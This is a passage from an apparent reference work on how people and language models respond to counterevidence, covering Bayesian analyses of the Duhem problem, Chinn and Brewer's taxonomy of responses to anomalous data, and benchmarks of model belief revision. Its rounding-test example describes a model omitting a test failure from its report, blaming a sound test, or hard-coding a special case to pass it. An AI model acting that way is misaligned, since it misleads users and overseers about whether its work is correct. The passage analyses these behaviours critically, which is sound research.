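Setting r = 1 gives Strevens's formula, and r = 0.02 gives Dorling's figures. The table shows the posterior probabilities of h and a for three pairs of priors.

| Priors of h and a | Alternatives predict the result (r = 1) | Alternatives rarely predict it (r = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.90 and 0.003 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.08 and 0.91 | 0.75 and 0.17 |
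| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.13 and 0.78 | 0.56 and 0.07 |

When r = 1, whichever statement started out more probable stays more probable. When r is small, the auxiliary gets most of the blame even if it started out more probable. Dorling concluded that philosophers had been wrong to expect that the least probable statement in a refuted group should always get most of the blame.

This protection does little for a model defending its code. If the function is not correct, it contains a bug, and we would expect a bug to make a correct test fail, which puts r close to 1. Dorling makes a similar point about Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Living standards rose, as rival theories would readily have predicted, so no added assumption could spare Marx's theory serious damage. In his original 1979 paper, quoted in *The Duhem Problem* (2018), Dorling said that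 scientists may disregard a refutation only if the theory is substantially more probable than not and no plausible rival readily explains the result. *The Duhem Problem* argues that this leaves scientists without help when they need it most, in a contest between two major theories. That criticism is too harsh, because the formula still applies when r is near 1, although it then gives the theory much less protection.

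In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's third assumption is much stronger than it looks. It holds only if P(e|h∧¬a) = P(e|¬h), meaning that the observation is exactly as probable when h is true and the auxiliary false as it is when h is false. In the Moon case the first probability is 1 and the second is about 0.41. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim. He had set out to isolate one part of the evidence's effect, the part that comes from refuting the pair. The full effect is a product of two factors:

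P(h|e) = P(h|¬(h∧a)) × P(e|h∧¬a)/P(e|¬(h∧a))

The first factor is Strevens's formula. For the Moon it equals 0.78, and multiplying by the second factor, about 1.15, raises the result to 0.897. Strevens's reply therefore successfully defends the formula, but anyone who wants to know how strongly to believe h also needs to calculate or estimate the second factor.

Sometimes the second factor is so large that a failed prediction supports the theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists could not explain the discrepancy, but they still took the result as strong support for the theory, because an effect anywhere near that size would have been very improbable if the theory were false. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained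 the discrepancy.

### Three excuses or one

Suppose that three different tests fail and the model has a separate excuse for each. It gives each test a 0.1 chance of being wrong, and its function again starts at 0.9. If the function is correct, all three tests must be wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the function is faulty, suppose that each test has a 0.5 chance of failing, since a bug need not affect every test. Three failures then have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The odds on the function being correct become

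9 × 0.001/0.125 = 0.072, a probability of about 0.07

No single excuse is outlandish, but each failure divides the odds by five, so the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.64, then 0.26, then 0.07.

Now suppose the model has one excuse for all three failures: the environment in which the tests run is broken. It gives this a prior of 0.05, half the probability of any one of the separate faults. If the environment is broken, every test fails. The odds become

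9 × 0.05/0.125 = 3.6, a probability of about 0.78

A single assumption that is less probable than each of the three others is thus still far more probable than all three together, because the model multiplies by its low probability only once.

Both calculations make simplifying assumptions. The first treats the faults in the three tests as independent. If one person misread the specification and wrote all three tests, a single mistake could explain every failure, and the case would resemble the second. The first calculation also assumes that a wrong test always fails a correct function. The second ignores the small chance that a correct function failed because of separate faults in the three tests, which would raise the result only to 0.79. More importantly, it ignores the possibility that the function is faulty and the environment is broken too. Including this raises the probability that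 a faulty function fails all three tests from 0.125 to about 0.17, and the result drops to 0.73.

With that correction, further failures can raise the probability that the function is correct. If ten tests fail, a broken environment becomes a much better explanation than a bug that happens to affect all ten, and the probability returns to about 0.90. Programmers also suspect the environment when everything fails at once. A broken environment is now very probable, so that explanation is worth testing, for instance by running a program known to work.

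The result also depends on how specific the excuse is. "Something is odd about these tests" fits a pass as well as a failure. If it gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, it explains three failures no better than a bug does, and the probability that the function is correct ends at about 0.31 instead of 0.78. The special pot excuse has the same weakness.

The broadest assumption of this kind is that the whole situation is staged. Some deployed models have suspected this of real events.

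### Stubborn but coherent

In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) uses Strevens's formula to argue that people who resist contrary evidence are not necessarily irrational. Someone with a strong prior for a core claim and a weaker one for an auxiliary hypothesis should blame the auxiliary hypothesis, and can do so without wishful thinking. Gershman treats "ad hoc" as only a label for hypotheses that have low prior probability but make the observation highly probable, and he judges such hypotheses entirely by those two probabilities.

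The argument depends on what Gershman calls the consistency assumption, that any replacement for the original auxiliary hypothesis must make the observation practically certain. He derives this from two tendencies that psychologists have found in people, considering only a few possible causes (*sparsity*) and expecting causes to work without exception (*determinism*). For example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it worked by chance. These tendencies make the assumption plausible as a description of how people think, but they don't make it reasonable, because someone who considers only explanations that fit the observation perfectly will overrate any excuse invented to fit it.

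Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that manipulated the auxiliary hypothesis directly. Dorfman and colleagues asked people to choose repeatedly between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. They told some participants that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace the contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Rocks are stronger evidence about a mine when the tycoon is around, because he never puts them there, than when the bandit is, because he might have. Gershman reports that participants did learn more from rocks in the tycoon condition, as the Bayesian analysis predicts. They also showed a general bias towards good news, perhaps because of their temperaments.

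Gershman admits that other theories, including motivated reasoning, can explain many of the findings he surveys. Critics of Bayesian psychology say that its proponents can choose priors to fit any behaviour, which would make Bayesian explanations ad hoc themselves. Gershman answers that once an experimenter has measured or imposed someone's prior and likelihoods, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior. Such experiments typically find that people use both prior and evidence but do not follow the rule exactly. When he wrote his review, nobody had systematically tested his account of auxiliary hypotheses in this way.

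### Conspiracy theories

In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) apply the same formula to conspiracy theories, such as the belief that Princess Diana is still alive. Footage of her funeral refutes that belief only if we also assume the auxiliary hypothesis that the media report reliably. A believer can drop that hypothesis and assume a cover-up, which follows Bayes' rule if the core belief was strong enough. They conclude that the fault in such beliefs need not lie in how people update them.

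They use Strevens's distinction between glorious and desperate rescues to separate good cases from bad ones. Positing Neptune was a glorious rescue. So was suspecting that President Nixon's administration was lying when it denied involvement in the Watergate break-in, a suspicion that the tapes from his office later confirmed. Their example of a desperate rescue involves the belief that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. Shown a photograph of Gates receiving the vaccine, a believer might say that he had bribed the nurse to inject salt water. If the assumption that health workers are trustworthy has a much better track record than the theory about Gates, the believer has blamed the wrong statement.

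Poth and Dolega also argue that a belief system must eventually fall if evidence keeps contradicting it. That is true when each new piece of evidence needs a new excuse, as with the three separate tests. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. They claim the missing people emigrated. Immigration statistics contradict this, so they say someone falsified the statistics, and then have to explain why.

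But the argument fails when one assumption covers all the evidence in advance. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that Diana is alive and, if she is, 0.2 to a cover-up thorough enough to fake everything. Funeral footage is certain if she is dead or if there is such a cover-up. The first footage reduces the odds that she is alive from 9 to 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, a probability of 0.64. After that, photographs are equally likely whether she is dead or the cover-up is real, so a thousand more would leave the probability at 0.64. Only evidence that a cover-up would not produce could lower it further.

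### When belief moves the wrong way

People's beliefs sometimes respond to evidence in ways that a strong prior doesn't seem to explain. *Troubles with Bayesianism* (Mandelbaum, 2018) describes experiments in which people formed a theory about whether good firefighters take more risks or fewer. Even some who had only thought about a possible connection kept believing in it after the experimenters showed them plenty of invented data pointing the other way. It is hard to see why merely considering an idea should give it a prior strong enough to withstand that much contrary data.

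Mandelbaum's main evidence is a 1975 experiment by C. Daniel Batson. Participants read a fictitious article reporting that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted they knew Jesus was not the Son of God. Believers who rejected the article did not change their view, but those who accepted it became more convinced that Jesus was the Son of God. Mandelbaum argues that no choice of priors can reproduce this result, because these people had accepted the evidence against their belief. He attributes it to a "psychological immune system" that relieves the discomfort people feel when a belief they identify with is threatened.

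Bayes' rule supports the core of this objection. A person who agrees that e is more probable if h is false cannot consistently become more confident in h after learning e. But Batson's participants may not have agreed to that. They reported whether they believed the article, but not how probable such letters would be if Jesus were the Son of God. Someone could think the letters were genuine but their writers were mistaken, though this would explain an unchanged belief better than a stronger one. Participants also decided for themselves whether to believe the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

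The same dispute arises over a better-known experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite conclusions and both sides became more confident in their views. Gershman cites a Bayesian model that explains this if readers take unwelcome results as a sign of biased research. Mandelbaum replies that the model's priors are implausible because they require people to assume that most others disagree with them, whereas people usually overestimate how many agree. He is right that finding priors that would explain the result does not show that people have those priors.

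### Where the starting probabilities come from

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to an example from chemistry, which *The Duhem Problem* examines. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine should then have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83, and Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. Given the chlorine result, the probability of the hypothesis falls only to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements are accurate falls to 0.073. These figures follow if a reading of 35.83 is twice as probable when the hypothesis is true and the measurements are inaccurate as when the hypothesis is false.

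Prout was wrong about chlorine, whose atomic weight is about 35.45 because natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different masses. That alone does not discredit the calculation, since a reasonable belief can be false. The prior of 0.9 is a more serious problem. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists in continental Europe were always sceptical of the hypothesis. A sceptic who gave it a prior of 0.3 and agreed with everything else would end at 0.26 and would still give the measurements a 0.45 chance of being accurate. Both sides would have applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule therefore replaces Duhem's question of which statement to blame with the question of which priors to start with.

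In a dispute over blame, whether shared evidence brings people into agreement depends on the kind of evidence, although Bayesians often say it will do so whatever their priors. Suppose one observer gives a probability of 0.9 that the function is correct and 0.6 that the test is, and another gives 0.6 and 0.9. After the test fails, their probabilities that the function is correct are 0.78 and 0.13. Running the test again, however many times, would change neither. An independent check of the test can settle the disagreement. If the test is checked against the specification and passes, the two probabilities fall to 0.08 and below 0.01.

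Poth and Dolega want priors to reflect track records. This is partly feasible for a model's code, because someone can count how often its functions have been correct and how often its tests have been wrong. But the result depends on which cases are counted. A model may be right about most functions but wrong about most of those that handle time zones. An assumption like "the whole environment is staged" may have no useful record. Dorling could only guess at what nineteenth-century astronomers believed, so he required his conclusions to hold across all plausible guesses.

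Whatever its priors, a coherent reasoner can't predict which way its own beliefs will move on average, which gives a test for models. Passing that test doesn't show that a model's priors were reasonable. A prior also has to be chosen before the result is known. Otherwise, a model that considered its test 99% reliable while the code was passing could lower that to 60% once the code fails, put the new figure into Strevens's formula, and get a probability of 0.78 that its function is correct instead of 0.08.

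## A classification of how models respond to counterevidence

A model can keep its answer by distrusting a test only after the test has failed, or in several other ways. Psychologists who study how people learn science classified the same kinds of behaviour long before language models existed, and their list is a good starting point.

### How people respond to anomalous data

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Chinn and Brewer collected laboratory and classroom cases of people meeting data that their theory could not explain, and sorted the responses into seven types. They later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998) and added "professing uncertainty" as an eighth type. All the examples in the table except the cook come from their 1993 paper.

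| Response | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Passes over the data without explaining them away | A girl who thought that mustard causes colds cited only the cases that fitted |
| Rejecting | Gives a reason for thinking that the data are wrong | Students who thought that a bulb uses up current saw equal readings on both sides of it and said "the apparatus is bust" |
| Professing uncertainty | Says that the data may or may not be valid | A cook is not sure whether to trust the thermometer |
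| Excluding | Says that the theory does not cover such data | Children who thought that blocks balance at the middle declared weighted blocks impossible to balance |
| Holding in abeyance | Expects the theory to explain the data later | A student who had read about quantum mechanics wrote "I'll tell you in 20 years" |
| Reinterpreting | Accepts the data but explains them without changing the theory | A six-year-old who expected a balance to tip like a seesaw said that it stayed level because both weights were light |
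| Peripheral change | Accepts the data and changes an auxiliary hypothesis | An opponent of Galileo admitted seeing mountains on the Moon but placed them inside a transparent crystal sphere |
| Theory change | Gives up the core claim | Chemists abandoned phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire, for Lavoisier's theory of oxygen |

The original seven types come from three decisions: whether to accept the data, whether to explain them (or explain what is wrong with them), and whether to change the theory. Chinn and Brewer considered the remaining combinations psychologically implausible and concluded that their list was complete, but they then found the eighth type when they tested it.

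People who reject evidence may blame the method, put the result down to chance, or suspect fraud. In one classroom, a teacher named Hesse hung two equal balls of steel wool on a balance and heated one. Most students expected the heated ball to become lighter. When it became heavier, several accused him of rigging the balance.

### How often people explain data away

Pickering and Monts studied undergraduates whose correct measurements in a chemistry laboratory contradicted their beliefs. Chinn and Brewer report that 45% of the students said the data were wrong. About half of these named a specific fault in the method, and the rest were vague or only asserted that there was one. An explanation that protects a belief from evidence can also spread through a class. The share of students who agreed that fossils "were intentionally put on the Earth to confuse humans" rose from 1% before a three-week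 unit on evolution to 7% afterwards.

In a controlled experiment, Chinn and Brewer (1993), *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, tested how prior commitment to a theory affects people's response to evidence against it. They had 64 undergraduates read seven pieces of evidence that a meteor impact caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some also read about a rival theory that blamed volcanoes. All of them then read a finding that conflicted with the meteor theory, for example that a layer of clay had formed over 10,000 years instead of a few months or years. Students counted as accepting the finding only if they rated both its validity and its inconsistency with the meteor theory at least 6 out of 10. Four of the 32 students who had strongly believed the meteor theory accepted the finding, compared with 6 of the 10 who had preferred the volcano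 theory.

Some of this resistance is reasonable, since one finding doesn't necessarily outweigh seven. An earlier experiment, described in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992), gave 54 students either five pages of evidence for the meteor theory or a single piece, and those with more evidence were less likely to abandon it. But a strong prior doesn't justify everything the students did. Some of the 64 had read a stronger version of the contrary finding, in which scientists had used two independent methods. Sixteen students rejected it, seven of them by attacking one method and ignoring the other.

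In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) asked people to explain, in their own words, conflicts between a report and later information. In one story, a psychologist's sketch based on tests of uncertain validity describes Tom W. as orderly, mechanical and unsympathetic to others. Participants, who know the tests are uncertain, then learn that Tom is training to teach disabled children. Across three stories, 119 participants blamed the original report in 37% of their answers. In about 52% they invented an auxiliary hypothesis, for instance that Tom had had a difficult childhood and wanted to help other children. The results differed greatly by subject. In Tom's story, 8% of answers blamed the report and 75% invented a hypothesis, while in a story about physical events 60% blamed the report and 35% invented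 a hypothesis.

In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports with cues to how credible each source was. They could have dismissed one of the reports, yet they invented auxiliary hypotheses in 27% of the conflicts. The rate did not clearly depend on which source was more credible, though with 29 participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The higher rate in the first experiment may be partly due to its instructions. Participants were given Tom's course as a fact and had to propose a theory connecting it with the sketch, which encourages them to make up a story about Tom.

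When people have to accept new information, they tend to make exceptions to general rules. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 62 participants problems with conflicting statements. In one, worried people find it hard to concentrate, and someone is worried but has no trouble concentrating. In 83% of the classifiable explanations, participants changed the rule instead of denying that the person was worried. They might say that some people cope well with worry. Psychologists call such an exception a *disabling condition*.

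In a second study, 60 people received a ready-made exception from a trustworthy source, and 86% of their revisions were of the broader kind, mostly changes to a rule. The study's design partly explains that result, since the exception was about the rule. A third study, also of 60 people, replaced the general rules with specific instances. In 67% of cases, participants changed more statements than necessary. Where one change would have been enough, they made between two and three on average.

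There is therefore no single human rate to compare a model with. Even within Papakonstantinou and colleagues' work, the share of invented hypotheses ranged from 27% to 75%, depending on the task. A fair comparison would use the same conflict and instructions for people and models.

### Eight responses of a language model

Chinn and Brewer argue that background knowledge can make people harder to convince, because it gives them objections. In the death penalty experiment, participants became less sure of their view after reading a study that contradicted it. They then read criticisms of the study's methods and became more convinced than they were at the start. A language model can criticize the methods of almost any study or test, so it will usually have an excuse. The important questions are which excuse it offers and whether the excuse has any support.

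This reference adapted the following classification from Chinn and Brewer's list. Like the definition of holding an answer, the types depend only on what a model writes and does. *Silent retention* replaces "ignoring", since a model may have processed the evidence without mentioning it. "Rejecting" becomes two types, because checking whether an instrument works is different from checking whether someone is honest. "Reinterpreting" and "peripheral change" mostly become *adding a special condition*, because telling them apart requires knowing exactly what the model assumed beforehand.

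| Response | Legitimate when | Ad hoc or otherwise unjustified when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent retention | The counterevidence is irrelevant, or the model has already answered it | The evidence bears on the answer and the user needs to know about it |
| Noting the conflict without acting on it | Little depends on it, or the model leaves it open for someone to settle | The model continues as if there were no conflict |
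| Blaming the measurement, tool or transmission | The model names a specific fault and has separate evidence for it, or tests for it | The fault is vague, or the model trusted the same tool while the results agreed |
| Doubting the source's honesty | There are signs of deception apart from the disagreement | The only sign of deception is that the source disagrees |
| Adding a special condition | The condition is present and has a known effect of the right size | Nothing supports it except the case that caused the trouble |
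| Narrowing or redefining the claim | The model had already stated the limit, or now admits giving up the broader claim | The model presents the narrower claim as what it meant all along |
| Suspending judgment | The available evidence leaves the matter open | A quick check would settle it |
| Revising | The evidence outweighs the support for the old answer | The model yields to mere pressure, or the new answer fits only one observation |

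Only some of these responses are rescues. Silent retention and merely noting a conflict add no assumption, so they cannot be ad hoc, though they can be careless or misleading. Suspending judgment temporarily withdraws the claim instead of saving it. Narrowing counts as a rescue when the model uses a new definition to make its original wording appear true.

Noting a conflict also differs from holding it in abeyance, which involves expecting the theory to explain the data eventually. When astronomers could not see the stars shift over the year, Kepler kept his theory and went on looking for the shift with more careful observations. A model that mentions a failed test and then submits its code has not gone on looking for an explanation.

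One reply can contain several types of response. A model might call a test unreliable, narrow its claim and change its code. An observer then has to classify each part separately and record what the model did next.

### A failed rounding test

Suppose a company asks a model for a function that rounds amounts of money to whole euros. Under the specification, amounts ending in exactly 50 cents round up. The model uses Python's built-in rounding and says that its function is correct. In a test, the function returns 2 for an input of 2.50, when the correct result is 3. The function is wrong because current versions of Python round halves to the nearest even number, so 2.50 becomes 2 and 3.50 becomes 4.

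In silent retention, the model reports that the task is complete and leaves out the test failure, which a reader can find by comparing the final message with the test log. A model that notes the conflict without acting on it might write "one test fails, but the function is ready". A quick check in this case is to read the failure message, which gives the input, the expected value and the returned value.

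The model may instead call the test *flaky*, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the code. This is a real possibility, particularly if another model wrote the test. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automated analysis flagged an average of 43.5% of tests written by AI agents as possibly flaky, against 30.1% of those written by people. These figures overstate how many tests are flaky, because the analysis only looked for suspicious patterns in the code. Reading the test is not a reliable way to check. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without extra training struggle to recognize flaky tests from their code alone, and that for some kinds of flakiness the test code may not contain enough information.

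A better way to check whether a test is flaky is to rerun it, as *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests for Industrial and Open-Source Database Management* (2026) did. Rerunning can't expose a test that is wrong every time, but a flaky test should pass on some runs. The probability of twenty failures in a row is about one in a million if the test fails half the time by chance, but 12% if it fails nine times in ten, so a model that suspects the higher rate needs more runs. If some runs pass and others fail, either the test or the function could be unstable. Running the test on a function that always returns the same value would help show which.

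Blaming the environment is somewhat plausible here, because Python 2, an older version of the language, rounds 2.50 to 3, so the same code would have passed there. This is easy to check, since one command prints the version number. If the model did develop its code in Python 2, that would explain the failure, but the function would still be wrong on the company's machines.

The model can check its claim that the test expects the wrong value by looking up the sentence about 50 cents in the specification. To check a claim that the specification itself is wrong, it has to ask the company, because testing can't show what the company wanted.

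A model might claim that someone planted the test to mislead it. The project's history shows who added the test and when, but that hardly matters, since a dishonest person can write a correct test and the specification requires 3 regardless. The essay *I defy the data* recommends that scientists who refuse to believe a result say so openly and make repeating the experiment a priority, instead of quietly discrediting the researchers. A model could likewise say that it doubts the test and then write a second one from the specification.

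The special-condition reply could be that computers store 2.50 as slightly less than 2.50, so it rounds down. Computers do store many decimal fractions inexactly, including 2.675, but they store 2.5 exactly. The model could check this by printing the stored value or trying 3.50. If all amounts ending in 50 cents were stored slightly too low, 3.50 would round to 3, but the function returns 4.

A model that narrows its claim says "the function is correct for amounts that do not end in exactly 50 cents". That is true and worth telling the company, but the specification also covers amounts that do end in 50 cents. Comparing this statement with what the model said before the test shows whether it has changed its claim. If the specification did not mention halves, the model would be right to suspend judgment and ask about them, but here it only has to read the one sentence that covers them.

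Finally, the model may attribute the failure to its own code. It could change the rule to round all halves up, or it could add a line that returns 3 whenever the input is 2.50. Both versions pass the test, but an input of 4.50, which should give 5, still gives 4 in the version with the extra line. A revision can thus be as ad hoc as an excuse, because the extra line only removes the conflict with this test.

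### 391 is not prime

Most of these replies are unavailable in simple arithmetic. Suppose a model says that 391 is prime, meaning that no whole numbers other than 1 and 391 divide it, and a user replies that 391 = 17 × 23. The user's objection depends only on the auxiliary hypotheses that the multiplication is right, that both sides mean the same thing by "prime", and that they are reading the same number. The multiplication is easy to check: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, and 340 + 51 = 391. Repeating the calculation a different way would quickly reveal a mistake.

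The user's honesty doesn't matter, because 17 × 23 is 391 whoever says so. No special condition changes the result, as altitude changes the boiling point of water. Once the model has done the multiplication, it has no reason to suspend judgment. It could truthfully say that 391 has no divisor between 2 and 16, but that is a different claim. It could also say that the question contained a copying error and should have asked about 397, which is prime. Rereading the question would show whether that was true, but 391 would not be prime either way.

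A model determined to defend its claim that 391 is prime could still say that the number is written in base 12, where 391 stands for the decimal number 541, which is prime. But if every number in the exchange is in base 12, 17 × 23 is 369, so the model would also have to say that the user was wrong to get 391. Nothing in the conversation suggests base 12, so the model's only reason for choosing it would be to save its answer.

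A strong prior gives little protection in such a case. By Strevens's formula, if the model was 99% sure that 391 is prime, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the auxiliaries are false, the probability that 391 is prime falls to about 0.0001. People also do much better when the evidence is this clear. In an experiment by Mynatt and colleagues that Chinn and Brewer describe, 91% of participants who obtained unambiguous evidence against their hypothesis changed to a correct or partly correct one. Some of the excuses become plausible again when the arithmetic is harder. If the number had forty digits and someone had multiplied the factors by hand, a slip would be a serious possibility until a computer had checked the product.

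### The same reply can be right or wrong

The type of a response does not determine whether it is legitimate. If the company's specification instead required rounding halves to the nearest even number, the function would be correct. The reply "The test expects the wrong value" would then be well supported, and changing the function to satisfy the test would be caving. The model's words are the same under either specification, so an observer cannot judge the reply without seeing the specification.

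Tests are wrong often enough for this to matter. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software and their solutions are tested. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, and so at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some are too strict and others too vague or misleading.

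Suppose, as a simplification, that 30% of tests are wrong and reject correct code. If a model writes correct functions 90% of the time, Strevens's formula gives a function that fails a test a 73% chance of still being correct. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the chance is 31%. Blaming the test is more reasonable for the stronger model.

Neither figure shows that a particular test is wrong. Gorman told participants in a rule-guessing experiment that data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. According to Chinn and Brewer, participants often rejected the contrary data, apparently assuming it belonged to the faulty 20%. A known error rate is a good reason to check a test, but a model that uses it to dismiss every failure makes the same mistake.

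Vulcan was a reasonable rescue that turned out to be false, but giving up a rescue for a good reason can also be a mistake. In 1912 a skull was reported from Piltdown in England that seemed to belong to an early relative of humans. Several scientists replied that a human skull and an ape's jaw had ended up together by chance. The hoaxer then planted similar pieces at a second site. The scientists thought the same mixture was too unlikely to occur twice by accident, so they accepted the skull as genuine, although they had been right that the bones did not belong together. Fraud would have explained both finds, but it took another forty years to expose the hoax.

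## Experiments on which statement a model gives up

An observer has to check the specification and what the model did next to judge whether the model is right to blame a failed test. Researchers can avoid much of this work by constructing a conflict between a general claim and a contrary case, then recording which of the two the model gives up.

### A shark in a lake

Kim and Thorne wanted to know whether models protect well-established facts in the way Quine thought people do, by giving up less central beliefs first. They took 1,709 one-sentence facts from a collection of school science, such as "sharks live in oceans". For each fact, the model GPT-3.5 wrote a contrary observation, such as a shark living in a freshwater lake, and several explanations. Kim and Thorne kept two explanations per fact. One flatly denies the fact ("sharks do not live in oceans"), and the other saves it by citing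 a special condition or a mistaken observation. They then set three tasks:

- *Abduction*: the model reads the observation and picks the better of the two explanations. The prompt does not state the fact.
- *Revision*: the model reads the observation, the fact, and a sentence saying that there was no special condition or no mistake. It picks the statement that is "more likely to be revised".
- *Argument generation*: the model reads the fact, labelled as a hypothesis, and the observation, and writes its own conclusion.

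An answer that keeps the fact is a *peripheral response*, and the *peripheral response ratio* is the number of such answers divided by the number of items. The table shows this ratio as a percentage, along with the difference in percentage points between the first two tasks.

| Model | Abduction | Revision | Abduction minus revision | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0 | 81.3 | −20.3 | 6.0 |
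| Flan-T5-Large | 66.2 | 48.9 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 81.0 | 34.2 | 46.8 | 10.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1 | 7.1 | 76.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 62.1 | 47.6 | 14.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 64.3 | 42.8 | 21.5 | 38.4 |
| Phi-2 | 90.9 | 62.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 15.6 | 63.9 | 32.5 |

Someone who thinks the best explanation is that the observation was mistaken should also revise the statement that nobody made a mistake. The first two columns should therefore be about equal, but for GPT-4 they differ by 63.9 points. This means that on at least 63.9% of the items, GPT-4 protected the fact in the abduction task and gave it up in the revision task. For example, when the observation was that the kidney is not in the abdomen, it chose to revise the fact that the kidney is in the abdomen and kept the statement that nobody made a mistake. In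 the Flan-T5 family, larger models protected the fact more often in the abduction task and less often in the revision task.

Kim and Thorne suggest that models have had a lot of practice at explanation tasks, and that asking for an explanation already encourages them to look for a special condition. The answer options also make the reversal less strange. "Sharks do not live in oceans" is a poor explanation of one shark in a lake because it claims far more than anyone observed, so a model can reject it without specially protecting the fact. But revising "sharks live in oceans" may only mean changing it to "most sharks live in oceans", which is true, since bull sharks swim up rivers. The people Vasileiou and colleagues studied usually did the same. The kidney answer is harder to excuse, because a mistaken observation is far more likely than an error in basic anatomy.

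A high ratio doesn't always indicate good judgement either. One item sets the fact that a metal is "usually" solid at room temperature against the observation that mercury is a liquid. The two are compatible, so neither needs defending. The scoring in the argument generation task was generous. Kim and Thorne counted an answer as peripheral unless it completely rejected the fact, and their examples of peripheral answers include the reply "Monkeys can lay eggs" to a report of a monkey laying eggs. That reply accepts the observation and does nothing to defend the fact.

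The models also seem to have treated the observation as given. In a sample of 250 items, they saved the fact more often when this meant adding an outside condition than when it meant denying the observation. That is a sensible way to read a puzzle, but a model that treated readings from a real instrument the same way would miss the instrument's errors. Ten people also took part, five in each forced-choice task. In the revision task, three of the five saved the fact more than half the time, and all five did so more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

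A forced choice can show which of two sentences a model prefers under one wording, but not whether the model would have thought of the special condition or checked that it held. All nine models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The reversal is still a reason to present the same conflict to a model in more than one way before concluding that it protects its claims or gives them up too easily.

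### Updates that agree and updates that oppose

Many of Kim and Thorne's items have no agreed right answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this problem by generating conversations from explicit rules, so that an algorithm can work out the correct answer at every turn. In a simple case, tools are generally made of titanium and a Zibber is a tool. The correct conclusion is that the Zibber is made of titanium, until an update states that it is not. Other updates support the conclusion, change an irrelevant property, or come from an expert who contradicts a more reliable one. The names are invented so that models cannot answer from memory.

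The test set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Some conversations use *default reasoning*, in which a conclusion follows from a chain of rules that generally hold. Others use *inheritance*, in which members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, including one both with and without extended reasoning before each answer.

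Their main measure uses only turns on which the model has just answered yes, whether or not that was correct. The next update either supports the hypothesis or defeats it. The *bias gap* is

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after opposing updates

It is 0 if the model handles both equally well, and 1 if it is always right after support and always wrong after opposition.

| Model | Accuracy after support (default reasoning) | Accuracy after opposition (default reasoning) | Bias gap (default reasoning) | Bias gap (inheritance) |
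|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.597 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.224 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 0.179 |
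| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.307 |

In default reasoning, eight of the ten configurations have a clear gap, ranging from 0.082 for Gemma-4-12B to 0.935 for GPT-5.1. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the measure doesn't establish that. The correct answer is normally still yes after a supporting update, whereas an opposing update normally requires a different answer. A model that always said yes would therefore have a gap of 1 without favouring its earlier verdict. Turns on which the model has just said no and the update supports the hypothesis could help separate confirmation bias from a general habit of saying yes, but the analysis leaves them out. Such a habit can't fully explain GPT-5.1's gap, because the model was right after 71.2% of opposing updates in the inheritance problems.

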